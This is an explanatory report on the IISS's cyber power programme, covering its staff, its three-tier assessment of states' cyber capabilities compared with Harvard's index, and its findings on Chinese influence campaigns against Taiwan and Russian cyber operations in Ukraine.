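# The IISS Cyber Power and Future Conflict programme and its work on military AI

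## What is the programme, and who has run it?

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) is a think tank in London that studies armed conflict and the politics around it. Its Cyber Power and Future Conflict programme studies how states use computer networks to gain influence over one another and how new technology may change war. The programme's largest project so far compares countries' strength in cyberspace. Its interests also include artificial intelligence in warfare, but other teams at the institute write about that too, so one team's work is easily credited to another.

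The institute dates from 1958, and its founders were mainly concerned with nuclear weapons, according to the reference entry *International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS)* (2016). It is a registered charity with offices in London, Washington, Manama, Singapore and Berlin, according to the publisher's description of *Survival* (2023) carried by the bookseller Abbey's. The description also calls the IISS the world's leading authority on political–military conflict, which is advertising, though governments do take the institute seriously.

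They encounter its research in print and at meetings. The institute publishes *The Military Balance*, a yearbook of each country's forces, equipment and defence spending; *Survival*, a journal that appears every two months; *Strategic Survey*, an annual review of world affairs; *Strategic Comments*, a series of short online analyses; and the Adelphi series of books. The cyber programme has published most of its own work in separate research reports. Since 2002 the IISS has also run the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly meeting in Singapore where defence ministers give speeches and hold private talks. The 2018 meeting included a session on artificial intelligence. Because the institute hosts ministers, its researchers get a hearing that a university department would struggle to get.

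The cyber programme appears to publish no budget or donor list of its own, and the annual accounts that British charities of this size file cover the institute as a whole. An outside reader therefore cannot tell whether a government whose cyber power the programme assesses also helps to fund it. In December 2016 *The Guardian* reported, from leaked documents, that Bahrain's royal family had given the IISS about £25 million over several years. The institute holds a large annual security conference in Manama, the Bahraini capital.

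### Changing names

The institute took up cyber conflict before it had a programme with "cyber" in the title. When it launched *The Military Balance 2010*, its director-general, John Chipman, warned that few people understood how to assess a cyber conflict. In The Hindu's *Cyberwar is 'rapidly growing threat'*, Chipman, whose institute grew out of the nuclear debate, compares the state of thinking about cyber warfare with that about nuclear war in the 1950s.

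Nigel Inkster, a former senior officer of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was the first to build up the work. He worked full-time at the IISS from 2007 to 2016, first as Director of Transnational Threats and Political Risk and then as Director for Cybersecurity and Future Conflict, according to the bookseller's author note, AbeBooks' *Nigel Inkster*. *Nigel Inkster*, a biography from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international body on which he served, gives the second title as Future Conflict and Cyber Security. The 2016 reference entry lists transnational threats among the institute's research themes but does not list cyber separately. The subject probably began within Inkster's earlier portfolio and only later became a programme, though reference works lag behind the organisations they describe.

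Inkster also led a "Track 1.5" dialogue on cyber security between Britain and China, which involved both officials and outside experts. He wrote a book on China's cyber power and co-wrote a 2015 IISS dossier on the cyber domain. The programme has remained interested in China since then.

The programme was next called Cyber, Space and Future Conflict. Sean Kanuck, previously the US national intelligence officer for cyber issues, was its director in 2018. Rafal Rohozinski, who co-founded the intelligence consultancy SecDev, was a consulting senior fellow until February 2019, according to *Rafal Rohozinski*, a speaker biography from Cnam, a higher education institution in Paris. The programme still used the name in mid-2021, when two of its researchers appeared under it on the institute's podcast. An undated IISS brochure uses another variant, "Cyber Capabilities and Future Conflict", as a heading.

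By October 2024 the programme had been renamed Cyber Power and Future Conflict. Naicker (2024) used that name when introducing one of its research fellows in *Redefining state influence in cyberspace*, published in the London weekly *Asian Voice*. The new name dropped "space" and added "cyber power", which the programme had spent several years trying to measure.

Julia Voo leads the programme under this name, according to SICW's *Moderator*, her biography for Singapore International Cyber Week, a government conference. She does so as a senior fellow at the institute's Asian office, so the person in charge does not necessarily have the title "director". The biography is undated, so it is unclear whether she still held the post in late 2026. Ben Schreer, who runs the institute's European office, is also Director, Defence, Technology and Future Conflict, according to German-British Chamber of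 Industry & Commerce's *Dr Ben Schreer*, a biography that lists his reports from 2025. His title may be a sign of a wider reorganisation that moved the cyber researchers under him, or the two teams may simply share the phrase "future conflict".

### The researchers

Marcus Willett came to the IISS after 33 years at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. He was GCHQ's first Director of Cyber, from 2008 to 2011, and helped to design Britain's first national cyber security strategy, according to Cnam's *Marcus Willett*. His first job at the institute was to devise a method for measuring cyber power that would help governments make national decisions.

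The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to measure military cyber power* (2018) had already argued to a general readership that armed forces had mostly used cyber means for brief battlefield advantages, and that governments were struggling to combine these means with other instruments of national power. The IISS study began in February 2019, according to Breaking Defense (2021), an American trade publication.

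Few people outside government could match Willett's knowledge of what an intelligence agency can do through a network. But he is also something of an interested party, because he had spent his career at GCHQ and worked on the study's method. The British chapter of the IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, the report that came out of the study in 2021, names GCHQ as the centre of a world-class strength. That judgement may well be right, and plenty of people who never worked there would agree with it.

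Greg Austin was the programme's senior fellow during its cyber power study and did much of the work of explaining it in public. On 29 January 2020 the IISS held an event on what it then called the Measuring Coercive Cyber Power project, where "coercive" referred to forcing an adversary to comply. Stacey (2020) interviewed Austin the next day for *The Future of Cyber Warfare*. The Social Cyber Institute, where Austin is an adviser, lists his later work. He spoke at IISS events in June 2020 on the weakness of China's cyber defences and in November on American coercive campaigns and how to assess them. He co-edited both volumes of the cyber power study, published in 2021 and 2023. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he took part in an IISS event on Russia, Ukraine and offensive cyber options.

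Franz-Stefan Gady, a research fellow, joined Austin and the political scientist Max Smeets at the November 2020 event. He and Austin also presented the first volume's results in *Measuring state cyber power*, an episode of the IISS podcast Sounds Strategic. As a military analyst, Gady brought an interest in what cyber operations do for an army in combat. He has since become better known for his field research on the war in Ukraine.

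Voo lived in Beijing for seven years and covered China's cyber and AI policy at the British embassy there, focusing on commerce and technical standards. Later, as research director of Harvard's China Cyber Policy Initiative, she led its part in unofficial talks between the United States and the Chinese military. SecureWorld's *About the Speaker*, a conference biography from her Harvard years, also lists a research affiliation with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose work included the long-term risks of AI. Just before joining the IISS, she directed cybersecurity and technology policy at the computer maker HP.

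From 2020 to 2023 she was also a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, where she led the team that produced the *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, the main rival to the IISS's own comparison of states. Unlike Inkster, Kanuck and Willett before her, who had all come from British or American intelligence, Voo had worked in diplomacy, universities and industry.

Virpratap Vikram Singh, the research fellow Naicker interviewed, has worked on the Cyber Power Matrix. This online platform began as the team's in-house collection of information on what states do in cyberspace.

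### Who else at the IISS writes on military technology

The think-tank directory Smart Thinking lists cyber as one of the institute's several thematic programmes, alongside nuclear policy, geo-economics, and conflict, security and development. It places the impact of new technologies under another team, Defence and Military Analysis, which also covers military capabilities, procurement and the defence industry. That team produces *The Military Balance*. Bastian Giegerich led it from 2015 to 2023 and became head of the institute in October 2023, according to the bookseller Akademibokhandeln. Many of the institute's views on AI-enabled weapons and software in armed forces probably appear in that team's work.

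The IISS assesses cyber forces in both *The Military Balance* and its cyber programme. *Military cyber capabilities* explains the method used in *The Military Balance*, which mainly covers active-duty forces responsible for operations in cyberspace. The article acknowledges that a full account of national cyber power would have to include civilian bodies and the rest of government, which the cyber programme tries to provide. The two approaches can give very different results. GCHQ, for example, is a civilian agency, so a count of what the British armed forces own would miss much of the British strength described in the cyber programme's study.

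Individual fellows also work across programme boundaries. Charlie Edwards, a senior fellow for strategy and national security, studies the effect of AI on national security with a focus on energy policy, according to Swiss Cyber Storm's *Charlie Edwards*. It is also unclear which programme produced some papers. *Russia's War in Ukraine* (Black, 2023) examined why Ukraine's cyber defences held up, a topic clearly within the cyber programme's subject, but its title page lists only Dan Black and the institute.

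### Three terms

The IISS defines *cyber power* as a state's ability to project power in cyberspace to reach strategic goals and exert influence abroad. Singh gave Naicker that definition as the basis for the Matrix. Because it concerns ability, a state can have a lot of cyber power and seldom use it, while a government that launches attacks every week may achieve very little by them.

A *net assessment* weighs a state's strengths against its own weaknesses and against what its rivals can do, instead of just counting ships or programmers. The phrase comes from the Pentagon, which set up an office under that name in the 1970s to compare American and Soviet military power. The IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021), which has the term in its subtitle, covers seven categories of capability and describes its method as "broad and principally qualitative". In practice, it assesses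 each country in paragraphs of argued prose, so the judgement of the people writing them matters a good deal, and so do the careers described above.

An *offensive cyber operation* is an action through computer networks that aims to disrupt, damage or influence an adversary. Spying alone does not count, even if the spy breaks in in exactly the same way as a saboteur. For example, the IISS's *China's Cyber Influencing and Interference* (2022), a chapter of the programme's report on cyber campaigns, treats China's theft of state and industrial secrets as espionage, but classes China's use of foreign social media for propaganda against political opponents as offensive.

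The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), another London think tank with a comparable team, draws the line elsewhere. Its page *Cyber Operations Programme* describes operations between states as those meant to cause damage, disruption or destruction to a device or network. A campaign of fake accounts breaks no device, so that wording would exclude it. The choice of definition affects any comparison between countries, since the three Chinese campaigns in the IISS chapter are all attempts at political influence. The line between spying and attack is also less firm in practice. An agency that gains access to a ministry's files to read them can later use that access to wipe them, and the victim may not know which was intended until it happens.

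### Main outputs

The list starts with a forerunner from Inkster's time.

- **2015:** a Strategic Dossier on the evolution of the cyber domain, with Inkster among its authors.
- **June 2021:** *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, the first volume of the cyber power study, on 15 states.
- **24 February 2022:** the IISS's *Great-Power Offensive Cyber Campaigns* (2022), on ten campaigns by the United States, Russia and China.
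- **2023:** the second volume of *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, on ten more states, which Asia Pacific Defence Reporter covered in *The impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine*.
- **October 2024:** the Cyber Power Matrix, in a beta version, with data going back to 2001 and a full launch planned for 2025.

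## How does the IISS judge a state's cyber power, and how reliable are the results?

The two volumes of *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* together cover 25 states. The research team wrote a chapter on each state, then sorted the states into three tiers without adding up points. The IISS contrasts this method with the "index-based approaches" of other organisations. It considers its own method broader because the chapters also cover how a country's digital economy affects its security, commercial position and armed forces.

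In an interview from early 2020, which Strategic Study India (2020) republished, Austin said the team had done thirteen country studies and had found American cyber power "miles ahead" of any other country's. The first volume, which appeared almost a year and a half later and added two more countries, had the same main finding. The lead may be so large that any method would show it.

### Seven categories, three tiers

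Every chapter covers the same seven categories:

- strategy and doctrine: what the government and the armed forces have declared about their aims in cyberspace, and the money behind it
- governance, command and control: who gives the orders, and to which organisations
- core cyber-intelligence capability: the ability to collect, assess and use intelligence from cyberspace
- cyber empowerment and dependence: what the economy and the armed forces gain from digital technology, and how far they rely on foreigners for it
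- cyber security and resilience: how well the country protects its networks and recovers from attacks
- global leadership in cyberspace affairs: influence over international rules, and alliances
- offensive cyber capability: the means to carry out offensive cyber operations

The IISS puts a state in tier one if it has world-leading strengths in all seven categories, and in tier two if it has them in some. Tier three is for states with strengths or potential strengths in some categories and significant weaknesses in others.

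This rule defines the top tier strictly but the two lower tiers loosely, so placement below tier one depends heavily on the researchers' discretion. A state with world-leading espionage and poor defences fits the descriptions of both lower tiers, while a state that is decent at everything but outstanding at nothing fits neither. The rule also doesn't specify how many categories count as "some".

### Britain as a worked example

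The chapter on the United Kingdom shows what the IISS accepts as evidence. For strategy, the researchers rely mostly on official papers. They cite the first national cyber security strategy of 2009, its updates in 2011 and 2016, and a budget of £1.9 billion for 2016–21, which was twice the previous sum and came during a period of austerity. They presume that one military manual on cyber doctrine is the most important, although its contents are secret.

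In the governance section, the IISS researchers describe the UK's National Cyber Force, which the government acknowledged in December 2020. The force puts people from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, MI6 and the defence science laboratory under one commander, and either the foreign secretary or the defence secretary authorises its operations. The researchers think that no other country has anything comparable and that the arrangement suits a state with less money and fewer staff than the United States or China.

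Intelligence is harder to document. For Britain, the researchers cite its record of detecting and naming attackers, reports by parliamentary committees, and hints in the files that Edward Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, leaked in 2013. Leaked files are better evidence of what an agency can do than ministers' speeches, but these were eight years old when the volume came out. Few other states have suffered a leak on that scale, so the researchers could not have had the same kind of evidence for every state.

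The chapter gives plenty of figures on cyber security. Despite its reservations about indexes, the IISS relies on one here, from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, which ranked Britain first of 175 countries in 2018. Britain's share of the world's phishing attacks, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, fell from 5.3% to 2.2% between 2016 and 2018. Almost half of British businesses still reported a breach within a year, at an average cost of £3,230. The 2020 edition of the same index ranked Japan seventh, but the IISS put Japan in its lowest tier.

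Evidence of Britain's global leadership includes programmes that helped more than 80 countries improve their security, and the sanctions against hackers that Britain and the Netherlands pushed through the European Union in 2019. The researchers call the evidence on offensive capability "understandably scant". It consists of ministers' statements, the Snowden files again, and signs that British forces tried out cyber operations in Afghanistan. The researchers conclude that it seems to support the government's claim to be a world leader alongside the United States.

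Most of Britain's weaknesses are in the category of empowerment and dependence. A government inquiry in 2020 found a shortage of cyber skills at every level, from basic to specialist. Britain also buys much of its telecommunications equipment abroad. The Chinese company Huawei supplied between 5% (O2) and more than 30% (Vodafone) of the equipment in the mobile operators' 4G networks. Government experts inspected Huawei's products down to the code, but there was no equivalent oversight of suppliers such as Cisco, Ericsson and Nokia. In July 2020 the government announced a ban on buying Huawei equipment for 5G and ordered all of it removed by 2027. The IISS thinks American export controls on microchips forced that decision by making Huawei's products less reliable.

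Some of this matters less than it first appears, because Britain has 88 landing points for undersea cables and so many separate internet connections that an attacker would have to disable several to have much effect. But Britain lacks the industry to build and export the equipment that may shape the future internet, so it can only manage the risks of using foreign equipment. The IISS placed it in tier two. Tier one requires world-leading strength in every category, so the staff shortage and the foreign equipment would probably have kept Britain out however good GCHQ was.

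### How AI enters the judgement

The IISS discusses artificial intelligence under empowerment and dependence, where it credits Britain's AI sector with "great strengths", based on a count of companies and a ranking. By 2018 Britain had about 6,000 AI-related companies, of which about 2,800 advertised themselves as working in AI. Some 400 of these specialised in deep learning, 300 in robotics, virtual reality and connected devices, 250 in recognition technologies and another 250 in data-mining for businesses.

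The 2020 ranking orders universities and companies by their contributions to the two leading AI research conferences. Oxford came seventh, Cambridge 22nd and University College London 30th. China's Tsinghua University came ninth, Peking University 24th and Shanghai Jiaotong University 43rd. The last figure does not fit the chapter's description of the ranking as a top-40 list. The researchers write that Britain was roughly level with China by this measure, "at least for now".

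They acknowledge how fragile that is. Britain missed the top 20 in another ranking, which counted publications on AI in health over 40 years. They also concede in a note that the conference ranking has weaknesses, "as do all rudimentary scoring systems".

These figures, which predate ChatGPT, provide very little evidence about military use of AI. At most, they describe a pool of people and companies that a ministry might draw on. A count of firms gives a three-person start-up the same weight as Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company, so it is debatable which country's power it adds to. The chapter explains deep learning as the use of "automated data analytics", which would also describe much ordinary business software. Conference papers are public, so any country's armed forces can read them. To judge military strength in AI, one would want to know which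 systems the forces have bought, whether they have the data and computing power to run them, and whether commanders use them. The chapter lists defence contractors that work with the Ministry of Defence on cyber research, but this doesn't show that the forces have AI in service.

### Who is in which tier

The United States is alone in tier one. In 2021 C4ISRNET, an American defence publication, reported that tier two consisted of Australia, Canada, China, France, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom, and tier three of India, Indonesia, Iran, Japan, Malaysia, North Korea and Vietnam.

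The researchers cite heavy investment, clear political direction since the mid-1990s, and intelligence with global reach as reasons for the American placement. They also judge the country's offensive capability probably the most developed anywhere, but "largely undemonstrated", in a passage quoted in Breaking Defense's *US 'Retains Clear Superiority' In Cyber; China Rising*. They add that its reliance on digital systems gives an advantage to adversaries, even those with unsophisticated techniques. This vulnerability fits poorly with a rule that also requires world-leading strength in security and resilience. Weeks before publication, criminals using ransomware caused the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, a main fuel line to the American east coast.

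The IISS placed China in tier two mainly because it found the country's defences weak by American standards and its policies for keeping critical infrastructure running at an early stage. The South China Morning Post's *US remains the world's dominant power in cyberspace* adds two more of the study's reasons, that China's analysis of the intelligence it collects is "less mature" than that of the United States and its allies, and that it depends on foreign companies for core internet technology. Russia has similar gaps, and to reach tier one it would have to improve its security substantially, win a larger share of the world's digital market and probably develop more sophisticated military tools, according to the passages in Breaking Defense.

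C4ISRNET reported that, according to the study, China and Russia probably surpass every country except the United States in offensive cyber capability. This is hard to reconcile with the study's British chapter, which describes Britain and the United States as the world leaders. The two statements are consistent only if "world-leading" is vague enough to include a country in fourth place. Comparison is also harder because China and Russia treat hacking as one part of a wider contest over information that includes propaganda and censorship. The researchers suspect that both therefore spend less than the United States on tools for disabling well-defended networks in wartime.

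Japan's place in tier three caused the most surprise. In *Is Japan Ready for the Growing Cyber Threat?*, the cyber defence expert Nawa went through the study category by category and found that it gave Japan real credit only for diplomacy. As Nawa reads it, the study shows that Japan's policies lack substance and its command arrangements are weak. Lack of money and the constitution restrict its intelligence work, and constitutional and political limits make it difficult to build an offensive force. Nawa thinks Japanese commentators were wrong to see the result as a national humiliation and should have treated it as a list of security weaknesses to fix.

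Still, the tier is broad. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that it puts Japan alongside North Korea, whose domestic defences the IISS rates among the worst in the world. By comparison, the IISS places Australia in tier two, even though it describes the country as still building up from a "low base". Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In the chapter on Britain, the researchers treat the alliance as amplifying a member's own capability, and all four members in the study are in the top two tiers, so membership probably contributed a lot to Australia's placement.

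The security company CYFIRMA quotes the IISS as calling strength in the core information and communications industries the "most decisive" factor in moving up a tier. For that reason, the IISS thought China was the most likely to join the United States in tier one and Japan the most likely to rise from tier three. So the seven categories do not carry equal weight in practice, although the tier rule doesn't assign them weights.

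The second volume added Brazil, Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. None reached tier one. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, Germany and the Netherlands were the strongest of the ten because of their place in the digital economy, their diplomatic influence and their membership of NATO and the European Union. Both have gaps in intelligence and offensive operations, but the researchers judged that partnerships with other capable states made up for these gaps.

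Estonia and Singapore have exemplary practices in security and resilience, but the IISS declined to call them world leaders because their intelligence capabilities are modest and they lack a home-grown technology industry and enough skilled people. Because the study measures power, a small country can evidently protect itself as well as anyone and still rank low. A minister deciding whose defences to copy would learn more from the chapters on Estonia and Singapore than from the tiers.

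### The comparison with Harvard

Harvard's Belfer Center published its first National Cyber Power Index nine months before the first IISS volume appeared, although TRT World wrote when the volume came out that nobody had comprehensively evaluated national cyber power before. The index's 2022 edition, by Voo's team, uses a formula to rank 30 states.

The Belfer Center starts from eight objectives that states pursue through cyberspace, including defence, foreign intelligence, domestic surveillance, destroying an adversary's infrastructure and making money. It measures capability with 29 indicators, rescaled to make them comparable. For each objective, it averages a state's scores on the relevant indicators and multiplies the average by a score for intent, which it derives from official strategies, public statements and known attacks. The state's total is the sum of the eight results.

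Because Harvard multiplies capability by intent, a weaker but more determined state can outscore a stronger one. For example, a state that scored 80 for capability on an objective and 0.3 for intent would get 24 points, while one that scored 50 and 0.7 would get 35. This fits Harvard's definition of cyber power as the effective use of capabilities to reach national objectives, whereas the IISS defines it as an ability.

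| State | IISS tier, 2021 | Harvard rank, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | One | 1 |
| China | Two | 2 |
| Russia | Two | 3 |
| United Kingdom | Two | 4 |
| Australia | Two | 5 |
| France | Two | 9 |
| Canada | Two | 13 |
| Israel | Two | 19 |
| Vietnam | Three | 8 |
| Iran | Three | 10 |
| North Korea | Three | 14 |
| Japan | Three | 16 |
| India | Three | 26 |
| Malaysia | Three | 28 |
| Indonesia | Three | Not included |

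Under the formula, Vietnam rose from 20th in 2020 to eighth in 2022 because its rank for intent jumped from 16th to third, while its capability stayed level. It was also one of only four states to score anything for making money, an objective that the team had not measured in 2020. Russia scored nothing for this objective, despite the ransomware gangs on its territory, because its government does not declare it as an aim. The team estimated some of Vietnam's figures, including the size of its military cyber force, from similar countries or related indicators.

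Harvard's Belfer Center, by contrast, ranked Israel 19th, below Spain and Singapore, while the IISS placed it in tier two and credited it with a lively private sector and significant offensive capability. The Belfer Center suspects Israel of hiding what it can do, and accepts that its index ranks secretive states too low. An analyst writing prose can give weight to a state's reputation without turning it into a number, as an index requires. The IISS's assessment of Israel is surely closer to the truth.

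The two projects agree on the leading states. Williams (2021), in *Evaluating China's Road to Cyber Super Power*, a paper from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, observes that both rank the United States first, with China behind but catching up quickly. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both teams relied largely on public information, so they could have missed the same things.

The narrower survey of military forces in *The Military Balance* uses indicators for which information can be found and adds a short text on each country, according to *Military cyber capabilities*. The 2020 edition arranged these as "enablers" and "indicators", a scheme that Nonproliferation eLearning's *Offence and defence of major cyber powers* recommends for comparing countries. The survey is useful for finding out what capabilities a military commander could use, but it does not sort countries into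 tiers.

### How far to trust the tiers

Secrecy is the most basic problem. The World Economic Forum article of 2018 pointed out that Cold War deterrence relied on each side knowing roughly what the other had. A government can show off a missile and still use it later, but a cyber tool often depends on a flaw that the target has not noticed, so showing the tool may ruin it. The IISS researchers therefore often write "probably", and they admit that little is known about North Korea's policies. Williams is more pessimistic and thinks an authoritative assessment of all Chinese cyber power "would likely be an exercise in futility".

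Emilio Iasiello, a former intelligence analyst, complained in OODA Loop's *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power* that the researchers never stated their assumptions or said which kinds of sources they relied on most. The complaint is partly fair. The British chapter has 29 notes, mostly to public documents. But one of its sharper warnings, that the armed forces will struggle to build expertise unless people can spend whole careers in cyber, comes from unnamed "specialists with deep experience" and has no note. A former GCHQ director worked on the method, so readers can guess where such remarks come from, but they cannot check them. Nawa reports that a 2018 assessment of think tanks' financial transparency labelled the IISS "deceptive", and concludes that readers should allow for possible bias.

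Iasiello also considers any such ranking subjective, whatever the method. The IISS hardly disputes this, since it calls its own method "principally qualitative". But an index also involves judgement. Harvard's researchers decided what counts as intent, and they count some indicators several times, under different objectives. Harvard does publish its scores by objective, so a critic can see where Vietnam gained its points, whereas Nawa had to construct a table of the IISS's verdicts on Japan from its prose. The IISS tiers would be much easier to challenge if the institute had graded each category, even roughly.

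In the OODA Loop article, Iasiello would instead measure the damage done by attacks that investigators have traced to a state, but concedes that known attacks reveal only part of a state's capability. Beecroft (2021), then at the Carnegie Endowment, also wants to look at effects. In *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities*, Beecroft compares the study to the measurements of two boxers before a fight. China steals data and gains access to networks that may prove useful only years later, and it uses digital tools at home to keep the Communist Party in power. A comparison made at one moment will therefore miss much of what China gains. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2021) made a related point, calling the study a "feel-good document" for Americans.

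The IISS concedes part of this, describing the assessments in the second volume as "a snapshot in time". Beecroft's argument means that a gap in capability is a poor guide to who is winning. It does not show that China belongs in tier one, since a state may pursue a patient strategy and still have weak defences.

As of December 2026, the first volume's tiers are five and a half years old and the second volume's are about three, and the IISS appears to have published no revision. The Cyber Power Matrix records what states do and does not update the tiers. Some of the evidence is older still, such as the 2018 count of British AI companies. The first volume came out before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which led many governments to strengthen their defences, and before AI systems could do much hacking on their own. Japan has since passed an active cyber defence law, which the University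 of Washington's *Cybersecurity Profile 2025* (2025) lists among its references. The law allows the authorities to disable a hostile server before an attack succeeds, which loosens at least one of the constraints that counted against Japan in 2021.

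## What did the programme find about how states use cyber operations?

The tiers describe states' cyber capabilities. *Great-Power Offensive Cyber Campaigns* examines how the United States, Russia and China used theirs in ten campaigns. The researchers warned that the future of such operations might be "as dire as the most serious predictions have suggested", but found that leaders in the three countries had yet to show much confidence in them as strategic tools.

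### How the researchers studied the campaigns

Of the ten campaigns, seven were American or Russian and three were Chinese. One Chinese campaign was against Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), one was against the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority in north-western China, and one supported China's claims in the South China Sea. In the chapter on China, the IISS researchers give no formal rule for choosing cases. They write that China began to use offensive means against political opponents abroad as early as 2012, in "mini-campaigns", and they examine three of these. They accept that the three look quite different from the American and Russian campaigns because China chose different kinds of target. The ten cases can therefore illustrate how each government behaves, but a count across them would mean little.

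The researchers asked how well China had organised itself for offensive campaigns and how it had used them for strategic gain. They summarised each campaign's intent, character and effect, and charted China's relations with each target over time on a seven-step scale from ally to wartime enemy. Readers can use this to see whether events went the way China wanted, but not whether the campaign was the reason.

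Most of the information comes from the US government and American companies. The researchers note that these sources publish only as much as serves a political or business purpose. No Chinese journalism compares with the reporting on American operations, and no retired Chinese officials have written significant memoirs on the subject. The campaign against Uighurs is the best documented, because security companies worked closely with the activists the hackers targeted.

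The evidence is also heavily weighted towards espionage. Of the 25 operations the researchers list for the South China Sea, 22 were espionage, which the programme's definition excludes. The researchers include the espionage cases partly to show the imbalance, and conclude that China has used offensive operations there far less than Russia has against Ukraine. This is reasonable, but it depends on what security companies look for and choose to publish.

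### The campaign against Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party

China's government regards Taiwan as its own territory, while Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) favours formal independence. The DPP held the presidency from 2000 to 2008 and won it back in 2016. According to the IISS, China's operations aimed to discredit the DPP and help its main rival, the Kuomintang, which formally accepted that there is one China. Their long-term aim was to eliminate the idea of an independent Taiwan. Cyber operations suited this purpose because Chinese leaders could deny them and they were less likely than military force to bring in the United States.

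China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency, has the main responsibility for influence operations in cyberspace. The armed forces' Strategic Support Force, founded in 2015, mostly carried out espionage. China dissolved it in 2024 and created a separate Cyberspace Force. The Communist Party's Propaganda Department and its United Front Work Department, whose job is to win over people outside the party, also had decades of experience in political persuasion. The government's Taiwan Affairs Office coordinates content with Want China Times, a Taiwanese media group. Before Taiwan's 2020 election, researchers from the island's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) linked the same office to 22 websites that spread disinformation, though the DPP was not a neutral investigator.

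The IISS lists 24 cyber operations against Taiwan between 1996 and 2021. About ten spread propaganda or false stories, another ten collected information, and three defaced websites. The remaining one, in May 2020, hit the electronic payment system of CPC, a state-owned oil refiner. The researchers still conclude that China does not appear to have used sabotage for political ends in Taiwan, and one attack on a payment system is weak evidence against that conclusion.

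Hackers sometimes combined spying with propaganda. In 2011 they broke into the email accounts of people working on the presidential campaign of Tsai Ing-wen, the DPP's candidate. In May 2020, days before Tsai began her second term as president, hackers phished the Presidential Office and then spread disinformation based on stolen internal documents.

Other stories spread without any hacking. In September 2018 a typhoon stranded travellers at Kansai airport in Osaka. Chinese news sites reported that China's consulate had helped to evacuate 32 Taiwanese, and users in China spread the story on PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board. People on Taiwanese social media then repeated it without checking it, along with the false claim that Taiwan's office had failed to help. The Taiwanese representative in Osaka later took his own life.

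Two months later the KMT's Han Kuo-yu was elected mayor of Kaohsiung, which the DPP had held for more than two decades. Pro-China television channels had given Han unprecedented coverage, and a disinformation campaign had targeted the DPP candidate. The researchers think this help made Han's rise possible. They rely partly on testimony from Wang Liqiang, an alleged Chinese spy who defected to Australia. Chinese police called him a convicted fraudster. The DPP also lost heavily elsewhere in Taiwan that day, so Han might have won anyway.

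Han then ran for president in 2020. Disinformation against Tsai appeared on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram, YouTube, PTT and the messaging service Line, and some of it came from content farms in Malaysia. The IISS researchers say AI was used to produce and distribute material, but they cite only one newspaper article for this and do not explain what the software did.

Tsai won with 57.1% of the vote to Han's 38.6%. She received more votes than in 2016, though her margin was narrower. The researchers credit Taiwan's better defences and its close work with social-media companies. Elsewhere in the chapter, they attribute the result partly to anger at China's repression of protesters in Hong Kong. If anger over Hong Kong decided the election, fact-checking may have mattered less than the researchers suggest.

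The campaign had failed in its main aim by 2021. The DPP was still in office, the Taiwanese public viewed China less favourably than the United States, and relations between Taiwan and Washington had improved. The DPP won the presidency again in January 2024, but with only about 40% of the vote, and it lost its legislative majority.

Espionage against the Uighurs served China better than its information operations did. Hackers used malware on phones to learn where Uighur exiles were and whom they spoke to, and the IISS connects this surveillance with extraditions from Egypt, Malaysia and Thailand. The researchers therefore judge China's information operations "less mature" than its spying, even though they write that in 2000 China was better prepared for influence campaigns than either the United States or Russia. They suggest that Chinese leaders gave such campaigns a low priority because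 they had other tools, such as economic pressure. Another possible reason is that propaganda techniques developed under censorship work badly on voters who can read a rebuttal.

The researchers conclude that China's intelligence agencies are well prepared to use cyberspace for political ends, but that its armed forces lag far behind. They find that the three campaigns they studied were less intense than the stakes suggested, especially over Taiwan. But all three took place in peacetime against relatively weak targets, so they think China might be more destructive in an armed conflict.

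The United States has been more willing to use cyber operations to disable systems. In February 2016 its defence secretary, Ash Carter, said publicly that US Cyber Command was attacking the networks of Islamic State, the jihadist group then holding parts of Iraq and Syria. According to Brookings (2018), Carter said the aim was to overload the networks and disrupt the group's command of its forces. Stuxnet, an earlier operation, was secret and, unlike the attack on Islamic State, took place outside any war. The malware damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and *Great Power Cyberpolitics and Global Cyberhegemony* attributes it to the United States and Israel.

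### What the war in Ukraine added

The campaigns report appeared on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, so it could not cover the largest test of offensive cyber operations so far. Many people expected severe cyber attacks. Just before the invasion, Willett gave an interview that SecurityWeek published as *Russia, Ukraine and the Danger of a Global Cyberwar* (2022). Later that year he wrote an article on the war's cyber dimension for *Survival*. Black followed with a phase-by-phase account for the IISS in March 2023.

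According to Black, Russian preparations began in March 2021, when hackers stepped up their efforts to get into Ukraine's critical networks and stay there. The cyber unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, reactivated some break-ins from 2019. The hackers mostly used simple methods, such as stealing passwords or exploiting publicly known flaws.

In January 2022 the GRU used a wiper, a program that destroys data, against Ukrainian organisations. Black thinks this was probably a mistake, because it wasted access to valuable networks and alerted defenders more than a month before the invasion.

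Russia used its more advanced tools at the start of the invasion. One wiper hit dozens of organisations, in fields from aviation to farming. Another disabled satellite modems on the Viasat network, which Ukraine's armed forces used. This was the only attack made public that was linked to a military target. Black attributes the choice of so many civilian targets to Russian doctrine, which values cyber operations mainly for the psychological pressure they put on an opponent.

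Russia struggled to keep up this pace after the first week. An attack that wipes a network usually also ends the attacker's access to it, and Russia had used up much of its stock of such access. When its plan for a quick capture of Kyiv failed, reported attacks paused for an extended period. Later attacks were more opportunistic, probably because the hackers had too little time to explore newly entered networks.

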